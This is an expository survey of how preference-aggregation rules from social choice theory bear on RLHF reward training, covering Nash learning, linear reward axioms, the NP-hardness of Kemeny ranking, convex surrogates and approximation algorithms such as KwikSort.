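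*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without a penalty, the latest version can approach the solution of the original game if some solution gives every response a positive probability. This condition fails in the example with five annotators, where the only solution is to choose response *a* every time. It is also unlikely to hold for open-ended text, because a maximal lottery never chooses a response that loses to all the others, such as gibberish.

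*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes self-play as an efficient way to solve the two-player game. But *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such analyses assume the algorithm already knows how people would compare any two responses. In practice it learns this only for responses that the policy generates, and may never learn that a rare response would win. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which the number of samples a standard iterative method needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, their bound implies at least a 50% chance that nine billion samples are not enough. Their method avoids this exponential growth by searching for informative responses. The obstacle here is missing data, since the game would be easy to solve if the preferences were known.

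Evidence that Nash learning produces better models is limited. In a summarisation test by Munos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred one Nash-trained model's summaries to those of a standard RLHF model about 60% of the time. They caution that the test wasn't meant to show that either method is better, partly because the two relied on different learned models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls some of the links between Nash learning, maximal lotteries and alignment "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

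### Is choosing b an error?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think so. They argue that a model should return the majority's favourite, which here is a, ranked first by three of the five annotators. They also object that the result depends on an irrelevant option. Without c, a beats b by three votes to two under every rule in the table. Adding c, which everyone considers worse than b, makes b the Borda winner, though nobody has changed their mind about a and b. In their experiment, removing the third colour changed RLHF's choice in the same way.

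The case for b is that everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five annotators rank a last. Replacing a with b gives three annotators an option one place lower in their rankings and gives the other two an option two places higher. The net gain of one place is b's one-point lead. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. On this view c is relevant, because its place above a in two rankings shows that those annotators would rather have no dose at all than a dose without a warning.

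This defence assumes that ranking positions measure how strongly people feel, which may be false. The two annotators might barely care about the difference between c and a, while the other three find the warning very annoying. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that broad acceptability favours bland responses over distinctive ones, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) raises a similar concern. Maximal lotteries also have a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare, although that is weak evidence about any particular case.

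So a developer who wants a compromise can defend choosing b, but it is harder to defend a method that chooses b only if the model happens to produce c more than a fifth of the time. Near-copies cause the same problem, because several rewordings of c would raise its share of the comparisons without adding a new opinion. Halpern and colleagues report a partial remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide when two responses count as close.

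### When standard training follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF often respects majorities in practice. They assume that for each prompt, every pair of responses gets exactly one label, from one annotator. The share of labels favoring one response over another is then 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. They prove that standard training then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. It doesn't satisfy Pareto optimality, because one annotator's labels may form a cycle.

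The assumption is realistic for some data collection. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI procedure in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields a label for every pair. When several annotators judge each pair, the assumption fails unless the developer reduces their votes to a majority label.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose that for each pair in the painkiller example, we draw an annotator at random from the whole group. The labels match the group's majority on all three pairs with probability 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 = 36%. In another 40% of cases, b wins both its comparisons and comes first. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. If one random annotator instead labels all three pairs, a comes first 60% of the time. Training follows the recorded labels,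 which may not reflect what most people prefer.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand prompts are so similar that the reward model gives the corresponding responses the same scores, then with one label per pair on each prompt, about 600 labels favour a over b and about 400 favour b over a. The reward model fits these combined shares, and b comes first again. In the colour experiment, for example, each comparison came from a single simulated person, but all 2,048 comparisons used the same prompt, and RLHF chose the Borda winner.

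*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) likewise presents the majority result as conditional on one evaluator per comparison. Xiao and colleagues themselves call it "largely incidental", a consequence of the cost of a second label. They recommend taking the majority vote before fitting when the data has several labels per pair.

### Was computing cost the reason?

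The history doesn't support the idea that developers chose the Bradley-Terry model because the Kemeny ranking is too hard to compute. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, seven years before Kemeny proposed his rule and 37 years before Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that rule NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues present the model as the standard statistical assumption about how people choose, and don't mention computational hardness as a reason for adopting it.

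The newer methods are designed partly around practical limits on training. Munos and colleagues want to avoid storing many versions of a large language model, and Swamy and colleagues want to avoid training two models against each other, which is unstable and takes more memory. Both groups abandon reward models mainly because a single score can't represent cyclic preferences and, for Munos and colleagues, because the score depends too much on which responses people compared. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention that a maximal lottery takes polynomial time to compute, but they recommend it for its voting properties.

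None of these papers shows that anyone considered the Kemeny ranking for training and rejected it as too slow. Developers also have a simpler reason to prefer scores. The language model keeps writing new responses during training, and a ranking of the old responses doesn't measure how good the new ones are, even if it fits the annotators' judgments well.

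## What changes when the result must be a trainable reward function?

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't keep a separate score for each one. It computes every score from the text with the same parameters, so a change that corrects one comparison also shifts others. Because the parameters are shared, the model can't produce most rankings, and training can even reverse a preference that all annotators hold.

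### Responses as points

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind, which they call *linear social choice*. Each candidate c has d numerical features x₁(c), …, x_d(c), and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(c) = θ₁x₁(c) + θ₂x₂(c) + … + θ_d x_d(c).

Training can change only the weights θ. In a similar, common design, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the *embedding*, and a final layer computes their weighted sum. The two designs match exactly if training doesn't change the embedding. A ranking is *attainable* if some choice of weights produces it without ties. By assumption, each annotator's own ranking is attainable.

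Of the three answers about a painkiller, a states the dose, b states the dose and adds a warning, and c refers the user to a pharmacist. If the only feature is caution, with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively, a negative weight gives the ranking a, b, c and a positive weight gives c, b, a. No weight gives the other four rankings, including b, c, a, which two of the five annotators hold. A second feature, with value 1 if the response states the dose and 0 otherwise, makes all six attainable. For example, weights of 3 for caution and 4 for the dose give b 7 points, c 6 and a 4.

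A linear reward function with d features can produce every ranking of d + 1 candidates if their feature vectors are affinely independent. A model with 768 features can therefore usually put four responses to one prompt in any order. But the same weights must score the responses to every prompt, and 500 prompts with four responses each make 2,000 candidates, which is more than the 769 this result covers.

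This limit affects compromise responses most. If a response's features are the average of two others', its score is the average of their scores, so it cannot score higher than both. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which three annotators each have a different favourite but all rank the same compromise second. A majority prefers the compromise to each rival, but no choice of weights would rank it first.

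### Counting the attainable rankings

With three features, each choice of weights is a point in three-dimensional space. The weights that give two candidates equal scores form a plane through the origin, with a different candidate ahead on each side. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, so there are 190 planes, which cut the space into regions. Each region contains all the weights that produce one particular ranking.

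A set of n planes through the origin divides space into at most n² − n + 2 regions. For 190 planes this is 35,912, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings of twenty candidates. The true maximum is a little lower, because weights that tie a with b and b with c also tie a with c, so the planes for these three pairs share a line. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1967 accounts for this and gives 33,632. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021) show in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* that the same overcounting occurs when people rank candidates by distance, but that for points in a plane it becomes negligible as the number of points grows.

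With three features, a computer can check every region to find the attainable ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. For any fixed number of features, the number of regions is at most polynomial in the number of candidates, which makes an NP-hard problem tractable. But the polynomial's exponent grows with the number of features. For twenty candidates, the bound is about 1.5 × 10^15 regions with ten features, and with 19 features every ranking can be attainable.

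### The hard problem returns with many features

Finding the weights of a linear reward function that contradict the fewest judgments is NP-hard when the number of features can grow with the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has its own feature, equal to 1 for that candidate and 0 for all others. Each weight is then one candidate's score, so the weights can produce any ranking, and finding the best weights means finding a Kemeny ranking, which is NP-hard.

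In machine learning terms, this is the problem of fitting a linear classifier to noisy labels. Each judgment that a is better than b becomes a data point, which is a's features minus b's. The weights classify the point correctly if they give it a positive score. If some weights classify every point correctly, a linear program can find them by requiring r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for each judgment. When annotators contradict one another, no such weights exist, and the task is to misclassify as few points as possible.

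### Convex losses and P = NP

The usual escape is to minimise a convex *surrogate loss*, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, in place of the number of contradicted judgments.

A surrogate is *consistent* if, given unlimited data, minimising it always minimises the original count, whatever the distribution of judgments. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan analysed when this is possible, and they extended the results in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013). They prove that finding scores with the lowest expected weight of misordered pairs is NP-hard. If a convex surrogate that a computer can minimise in polynomial time were consistent for this target, minimising it and sorting the items by score would give the best ranking. A close enough approximation to the minimum would do, because there are only finitely many rankings. No such surrogate is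 therefore consistent unless P = NP.

The result applies when the target is the weighted number of misordered pairs, each person's recorded preferences contain no cycle, and the surrogate must work for every distribution of such preferences. Items can receive any scores, so a limited reward class is not the obstacle. The implication holds in only one direction, since a proof that P = NP would not make any particular surrogate consistent.

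Some surrogates fail even when the best ranking is obvious. Duchi and colleagues define a "low-noise" condition: whenever a beats b and b beats c, the margin of a over c is at least the sum of the other two margins. The majorities then contain no cycle, and following them gives the best ranking. Even so, no loss that adds up a convex function of the score differences, weighted by the strength of each recorded preference, is consistent under this condition. Uneven data can cause the failure, as in this example:

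| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| b against c | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| a against c | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The majorities give the ranking a, b, c. If we fix c's score at 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a about 0.48 and b about 0.95, so b comes first. The 9–1 result suggests that b is much better than c, while the 60–40 result suggests that a is only slightly better than c. The eleven direct comparisons between a and b are too few to outweigh this. If every pair were compared equally often, the fit would follow the Borda rule, which always gives the right order under the low-noise condition.

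*Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) cites a further result that no convex surrogate is consistent for a version of the same target if it works by sorting one estimated score per item. This result holds whether or not P equals NP.

Duchi and colleagues' solution is to combine the partial preferences for each query and then fit scores to the combined data. They prove consistency for targets common in web search, which mainly penalise errors near the top of the list. For these targets, sorting items by an average value computed for each one gives the best ranking. Switching to these targets makes the problem easy, but it changes what counts as the best ranking. The original target would still be hard to compute with complete rankings, because it would be the Kemeny ranking.

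### Reversing a unanimous preference

A limited reward class causes another failure, even with complete and balanced data. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that fits a linear reward by minimising a loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for some profiles if the loss is strictly convex, or if it is convex and grows with how strongly the reward contradicts a judgment. The theorem covers two standard choices, the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss.

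Their construction starts with three candidates, a, b and c, and adds a near-copy of each. Two annotators rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. A third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three prefer c′ to c. With one choice of the distances between the copies, the Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.42 and 0.09, which give these scores:

| Candidate | Features | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
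| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

The fitted reward ranks every pair as the majority does except c and c′, the only pair on which everyone agrees. Weights of 1 and 4 would have reproduced the majority's whole ranking, so some reward in the class satisfies both axioms.

The reward function can put c′ above c only if its second weight is more than twice the first. The score gap between b and c would then be more than three times the gap between a and b, which would fit the data badly because the annotators split two to one on both pairs. Putting c′ below c worsens the fit much less, because the two have such similar features that their scores barely differ.

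*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators keeps the weights small, because large weights would produce a very large loss on the judgments that the reward function disagrees with. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the data, then have the most influence on how training uses the budget. An explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator.

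Minimising the number of contradictions exactly would not solve the problem. With unrestricted rankings, Kemeny's rule satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues show that its linear version does not. In their example, six annotators rank 20 candidates with seven features. The candidates form seven groups, and the ranking within each group depends on which of two weights is larger. Agreeing with the majority in every group would require θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁, which is impossible, so any weights must reverse at least one group. Six of the groups have three candidates and one dissenting annotator each. Reversing one of these groups contradicts five annotators instead of one on each of three pairs, which adds 12 contradictions. The seventh group is a single pair on which all six annotators agree. Reversing it adds only six contradictions, so the linear Kemeny rule reverses this pair.

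Training on majority labels, which turns an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit into the Copeland rule, restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority. Their proof again uses a compromise candidate that beats every rival but that no linear reward can rank first. The rule must therefore rank some other candidate above the compromise, and whichever one it chooses, there is a profile with the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer the compromise.

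### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. It fills the ranking one position at a time, trying the remaining candidates for each position in order of their number of majority wins. A linear program checks whether any weights can put the candidate in that position while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. The first candidate that passes gets the position.

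Twenty candidates require at most 210 linear programs, and 2,000 candidates require at most about two million. Solving them is slow but takes polynomial time, so computational hardness doesn't explain why Bradley-Terry training reverses unanimous preferences.

The rule has other drawbacks. It ignores the size of each majority, and two groups of annotators that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one together. It also assumes that each annotator's ranking is attainable. If one isn't, there may be no weights that satisfy all the unanimous preferences at once, and the rule may return nothing. The resulting weights can score new responses, but the guarantees cover only the responses in the data.

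### Larger models and better-spread comparisons

These failures can persist even when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, with only two features and three annotators. They place enough candidates to force the best polynomial into a particular shape, which ranks two nearby candidates in the opposite order from every annotator. The construction needs 8 candidates for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

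Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters. The result requires 27 candidates for a network with two hidden units and about 1.5 million for one with a hundred. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

These constructions use more candidates than the reward model has parameters. Developers who train a whole language model as a reward model often have more parameters than candidates. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, for instance, trained models with eight billion parameters on at most 263,256 pairs. The theorems apply more directly to a small scoring layer on top of a frozen embedding. They prove that bad datasets exist but don't show how often real data produce such reversals.

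Hollender and Kraiczy's other approach is to keep the linear reward and change the data. Each comparison can be represented as a vector, the difference between the two responses' features. If these vectors have equal lengths and cover all directions uniformly, minimising a suitable convex loss satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two annotators have different weights. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared. With such data, and with the overall size of the weights held fixed, each annotator's loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the annotator's. If a model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards that preference would bring them closer to every annotator's, so the original weights were not optimal.

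Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths of the differences vary. A developer can rescale the differences to equal length, but balancing their directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem assumes a continuous, perfectly even spread of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would approximate it closely enough.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with uniform data, although it is debatable whether it should hold there. If annotators fall into two camps with different weights, the axiom requires the model to adopt the larger camp's weights and to switch as soon as the other camp passes 50%. Hollender and Kraiczy note that developers may prefer a compromise between the two.

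### Letting individual responses deviate

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction, called *slack*, to the linear score of each response in the data, and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. They don't assume that the annotators' rankings are attainable.

Majority cycles would make some of the constraints contradictory, so the algorithm first removes a feedback arc set, a set of majority preferences whose removal leaves no cycles. It ranks the responses by number of majority losses, fewest first, and drops every majority preference for a lower-ranked response over a higher-ranked one. In a tournament, where every pair of responses has a majority winner, this drops at most five times the minimum number of preferences. A single linear program, which always has a solution, then finds the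 weights and the slack.

The slack exists only for responses in the data, so a new response gets only the linear part of the score, which has no guarantee. To improve the linear part, Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty for each comparison it gets wrong. Counting these errors would require an integer program that they can't solve efficiently, so they penalise the size of each shortfall, which is again a convex surrogate for the number of contradictions.

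They tested the method on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these groups, which gave 2,000 candidates, and used an embedding with 768 features. The figures below are for the linear part alone:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed | Total reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
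| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 seconds |
| Slack plus error penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 seconds |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 seconds |

The improvement over Bradley-Terry is 16.12 percentage points, which removes about 92% of the reversals. Nasipuri and colleagues describe it as a 16.12% reduction.

The comparison favours the new method because its linear programs directly target the majorities that the test counts, while a Bradley-Terry fit targets the shares. The main results also measure agreement with the data used for fitting. Each group of four statements forms six pairs, so 500 groups provide at most 3,000 comparisons for 768 weights, and a close fit might not carry over to new statements. The experiment shows that linear rewards can match these majorities much better than the Bradley-Terry fit does, but showing that the resulting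 reward model is better would require a test on new groups.

### When more features can't help

A developer could also add features until the desired ranking becomes attainable. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine what this can achieve. They compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows the exact share of annotators on each side of every pair, and split the difference in loss into two parts:

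excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The *embedding loss* arises because responses with identical features must get the same score. The *agreement cost* arises because no single set of scores can reproduce the remaining shares.

In the smallest example, three responses form a cycle in which each majority is two to one. If the embedding has only one feature and two of the responses share it, those two must get equal scores. The vote shares that remain visible average 50–50 on every pair, so the whole excess loss, about 0.057 per pair, is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that separates all three responses removes the embedding loss but also makes the cycle visible. The model still does best by giving all three the same score, so the excess loss stays at 0.057 per pair and is now entirely agreement cost.

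In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and conversations with chatbots, Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The preferences alone can't explain this, because the theory assumes that a larger embedding keeps every distinction a smaller one makes. Any scores possible with the smaller embedding are then possible with the larger one, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data can't rise. If the measured loss rose, the fitting procedure probably missed the best scores. Splitting the total loss into embedding loss and loss caused by cycles in the preferences is more useful as a diagnosis, because better features can reduce embedding loss but can't remove the loss from cycles.

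### Computation or the reward class?

Two hypothetical changes help separate the causes. The first gives the developer unlimited computing power but keeps the same rule and reward class. The second gives every response its own score but keeps the same rule.

| Problem | With unlimited computing | With a separate score for every response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard | Disappears | Remains |
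| Bradley-Terry misorders a and b when the data are uneven | Remains | Remains |
| Bradley-Terry reverses a unanimous preference in balanced data | Remains | Disappears |
| The linear Kemeny rule reverses a unanimous preference | Remains | Disappears |
| A compromise that wins every majority can't come first | Remains | Disappears, if the rule follows majorities |
| No scores can match a majority cycle | Remains | Remains |

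Only the first problem is purely computational. Duchi and colleagues' P = NP result belongs with it, since a developer with unlimited computing power could minimise the number of contradictions directly, without a surrogate. The three problems that disappear in the last column come from shared parameters, sometimes in combination with the loss. Uneven data distort the Bradley-Terry fit regardless of the reward class, and a majority cycle is a property of the annotators' preferences.

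## How close do fast approximation algorithms come?

A developer who can't compute the ranking with the fewest contradictions may be satisfied with one that has slightly more. Several fast algorithms find such rankings, each with a proven limit on how bad the result can be. This limit is called the *approximation ratio*. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 returns a ranking with at most twice as many contradictions as the best one, so if the best ranking contradicts 1,000 judgments, the algorithm's ranking contradicts at most 2,000. For algorithms that make random choices, the ratio limits the average number of contradictions.

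### Copying a random annotator

The crudest method is to draw one annotator at random and return that person's ranking. Its ratio is 2, and the proof needs only one pair at a time. Suppose a share w of the annotators prefer a to b, where w is at least one half. With probability w, the copied ranking puts a above b and contradicts a share 1 − w of the annotators. Otherwise it puts b above a and contradicts a share w. On average it contradicts

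w(1 − w) + (1 − w)w = 2w(1 − w).

Every ranking contradicts at least a share 1 − w of the judgments on this pair, so copying produces at most 2w times the minimum disagreement, which is never more than double. Adding up the pairs shows that the same limit of double the minimum holds for the whole ranking.

For the nine annotators who ranked the essay responses, copying one annotator's ranking contradicts 11.6 judgments on average, while the Kemeny ranking contradicts 10. Copying does worst when annotators nearly agree. Suppose 100 annotators rank 101 responses identically, except that each swaps a different pair of neighbours. The shared order contradicts 100 judgments, one per annotator, while any annotator's own ranking contradicts 198, because it differs from each of the other 99 on two pairs.

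### KwikSort

Ailon, Charikar and Newman published a better method, KwikSort, in 2005. It picks a random candidate as the *pivot*, puts every candidate that beats the pivot by majority above it and the rest below it, then repeats this within each group.

Suppose three annotators rank five responses:

- a, b, c, d, e
- e, a, b, c, d
- b, c, d, e, a

The majority prefers the earlier letter on every pair except one, since two of the three annotators prefer e to a. The ranking a, b, c, d, e reverses only that arrow. What KwikSort returns depends on the first pivot:

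| First pivot | Placed above | Placed below | Final ranking | Majority arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | e | b, c, d | e, a, b, c, d | 3 |
| b | a | c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | 1 |
| c | a, b | d, e | a, b, c, d, e | 1 |
| d | a, b, c | e | a, b, c, d, e | 1 |
| e | b, c, d | a | b, c, d, e, a | 3 |

The average is 1.8 reversed arrows, compared with a minimum of 1. With m candidates arranged in the same way, the average is 3(m − 2)/m, which is 2.94 for a hundred candidates.

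The expected number of arrows KwikSort reverses is never more than 3 times the minimum. KwikSort reverses an arrow only when a pivot separates its two ends and forms a cycle with them. For each cycle of three, let q be the probability that one of its members becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. Each member is equally likely to be that pivot, and each choice reverses the arrow between the other two. The cycle therefore adds q/3 to the expected number of reversals for each of its arrows, or q in total. Since a run can reverse an arrow only once, the values of q/3 for all the cycles through one arrow sum to at most 1. The best ranking must reverse at least one arrow in every cycle, so it reverses at least the sum of q/3 over all cycles, which is a third of KwikSort's expected number.

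The ratio is lower when it compares contradicted judgments instead of reversed arrows. In the example, the ranking a, b, c, d, e contradicts eight judgments and the other two rankings contradict ten each. Seven of these contradictions are unavoidable in any ranking, so reversing three times as many arrows raises the total by only 25%. KwikSort's ratio on this measure is 2 when every annotator supplies a full ranking.

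Running both methods and keeping the cheaper ranking lowers the ratio to 11/7, or about 1.57, because they fail in opposite situations. Copying an annotator costs little extra on evenly split pairs and nearly doubles the cost on pairs where almost everyone agrees. KwikSort pays only the minimum on a pair unless a pivot separates it within a cycle, and cycles require fairly weak majorities. Ailon, Charikar and Newman's bound follows from weighting the two costs by 4/7 and 3/7, since the cheaper ranking can't cost more on average than the weighted average. The worst cases are:

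| Situation | Copying, relative to the minimum | KwikSort, relative to the minimum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly unanimous pair outside any cycle | 2 | 1 | 11/7 |
| Pairs that a pivot separates, in a cycle with shares of 75%, 75% and 50% | 1.25 | 2 | 11/7 |

### Linear programming, weighted wins and arbitrary precision

KwikSort follows the majority on each pivot's pairs even when the majority is narrow. Linear programming can help it decide when to go against one. For each pair, let x(a, b) be a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a stands above b and 0 means that b stands above a. The program minimises the total number of contradicted judgments, subject to

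x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1 and x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≤ 2.

The second condition is the triangle condition that also limits the preference shares of a consistent population. For twenty candidates there are 2,280 such conditions, which a standard solver handles easily. The solution may contain fractions, so it need not be a ranking. To get a ranking, the algorithm picks a random pivot k, puts each other candidate a above k with probability x(a, k) and below k otherwise, and repeats this within the two groups. Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved a ratio of 4/3 for whichever disagrees less with the annotators overall, this ranking or that of a randomly chosen annotator. Van Zuylen and Williamson, whose work Peters cites, later showed how to choose pivots without randomness.

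With at most five candidates, the triangle conditions fully describe the linear ordering polytope, so the linear program finds the exact Kemeny ranking. With more candidates, its minimum is still a lower bound on every ranking's total pairwise disagreement with the judgments, so an auditor could use it to bound how far a published ranking might be from optimal.

Sorting the candidates by their weighted number of wins, which is the Borda rule, takes much less work. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that its ratio is at most 5. Therefore, whenever the Bradley-Terry fit in standard preference training follows the Borda rule, it contradicts at most five times the minimum number of judgments, although it was not designed to meet this bound. In the painkiller example, the fit contradicted five judgments, and the minimum was four.

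Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme, which the earlier method for matching a population's shares uses as its solver, has a ratio of 1 + ε for any fixed ε above zero. It starts from a ranking with a constant ratio and moves one candidate at a time until no move lowers the cost. If the remaining contradictions are a sizeable share of all judgments, it switches to a method that tries every arrangement of a small random sample of candidates and places the others accordingly. This method's error is a small fraction of the number of pairs, which is minor relative to the cost when the cost is large. If contradictions are rare, the ranking is already roughly right, so the scheme splits it near the middle and continues with each part.

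The scheme takes too long to run when ε is small. Even a running time of 2^((1/ε)²) steps would mean 2^10,000 steps to guarantee a result within 1% of the optimum, and the published bounds grow faster than that. The scheme is important because it proves that any fixed approximation factor above 1 can be achieved in polynomial time, but no developer could run it long enough to guarantee that accuracy.

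| Method | Ratio on contradicted judgments |
|---|---|
| Sort by weighted wins (Borda) | 5 |
| Copy a random annotator | 2 |
| KwikSort | 2 |
| Cheaper of KwikSort and a random annotator | 11/7 |
| Cheaper of linear-programming rounding and a random annotator | 4/3 |
| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme | 1 + ε for any fixed ε |

### When most pairs have no comparison

All these ratios assume complete data. Copying an annotator requires a full ranking, and the proof for KwikSort uses the arrows between the pivot and every other candidate. Suppose annotators have compared only a with b and b with c, and all preferred the earlier letter. The ranking a, b, c agrees with every comparison. If KwikSort picks a as the pivot, it puts b below a, but it has no arrow to place c. If it places c above a, the result is c, a, b, which contradicts everyone who compared b with c. No approximation ratio can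 hold here, because the best ranking has zero disagreements and any multiple of zero is zero.

Treating every missing comparison as a tie makes the guarantee nearly meaningless. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 5,000 compared pairs, with one judgment per pair. The other 494,500 pairs each count as half a contradiction in any ranking, which adds 247,250 to every ranking's total. A ranking within 1% of the minimum total may then contradict about 2,470 more real judgments than necessary, while a random order contradicts only about 2,500 of the 5,000.

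Feedback data are usually sparse, but sparsity matters only among responses to the same prompt, because responses to different prompts can be ranked separately if no shared reward model connects them. Sparsity causes difficulty when a developer collects many responses to one prompt but pays for only some of the comparisons. No comparisons are missing when a prompt has just two responses and they are compared, or when a labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt.

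The problem is then feedback arc set on a general graph. Building on work by Seymour, Even and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation ratio proportional to log n × log log n for n candidates. The ratio is a constant times this product, which with natural logarithms is about 3 for twenty candidates, 13 for a thousand and 36 for a million.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

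Until October 2026, theorists could rule out a constant ratio for general graphs only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a problem in which each variable takes one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and for every value of one it allows exactly one value of the other. With the values 0 to 6, a constraint might be x = y + 3, wrapping around to 0 after 6. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can find one by guessing the value of one variable in each connected group and following the constraints to the others, which here takes at most seven guesses per group.

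This method does not work if even a few constraints cannot be satisfied along with the rest. The conjecture states that, however small ε and δ are, there is a number of values k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied together from games where at most a share δ can. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the problem may be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

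An unreleased OpenAI model has proved the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes the proof, dated September 23, as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½. OpenAI published it on October 6 with a version in Lean, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists it among the results with a formalised main statement. Many complexity theorists had doubted the conjecture, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

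Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in 2008 that the conjecture rules out a constant approximation ratio for feedback arc set, the ranking problem, on general graphs. With the conjecture proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant ratio, even one as large as 100, unless P = NP.

The same release, *OpenAI Math Collection*, also reports a direct proof, which does not use the conjecture, that directed feedback vertex set is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. The problem is to find the fewest points, rather than arrows, whose removal breaks every cycle. Replacing each point v with an arrow from v to v′, as Karp did for vertex cover, turns it into feedback arc set with the same minimum, so feedback arc set is also NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor.

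As with other hardness results, typical cases may be much easier. *Tight Localizations of Feedback Sets* (Hecht, Gonciarz and Horvát, 2021) gives a polynomial-time heuristic for general graphs that stayed within a factor of 2 of the optimum in the paper's tests, but does not prove that it always will. A developer can also change the problem by collecting more data. Comparing all 190 pairs among twenty responses takes more annotator time than comparing 40 of them, but the approximation ratios for complete data then apply.

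### Counting agreement instead of disagreement

Ranking items from learned preferences is older than RLHF. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 2011), which first appeared in the 1990s, divides the task into two stages. A program first learns a preference function, which takes two items and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the first should be ranked above the second. The program then puts new items in the order that agrees best with this function. A developer who has trained a preference model for Nash learning would face the second stage if they decided to produce a ranking instead of a lottery.

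Cohen and colleagues prove that the yes-or-no version of the second stage is NP-complete, even if the preference function is a weighted average of sources that each sort the items into only three levels. With two levels, the second stage takes linear time, for the same reason that approval judgments make the Kemeny ranking easy to find.

Their greedy method computes a potential for each item, the total weight of its outgoing arrows minus that of its incoming arrows. It puts the item with the highest potential on top, removes it, updates the other potentials and repeats. Up to scaling, the potential is a Borda score, so the method amounts to recalculating the Borda scores after every choice.

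The resulting order has at least half the best possible agreement. Each arrow adds its weight to one item's potential and subtracts it from another's, so the potentials always sum to zero and the highest is never negative. So the chosen item's outgoing arrows, which the order respects, weigh at least as much as its incoming arrows, which the order reverses. Every arrow disappears in exactly one step, so the order respects at least half of the total weight.

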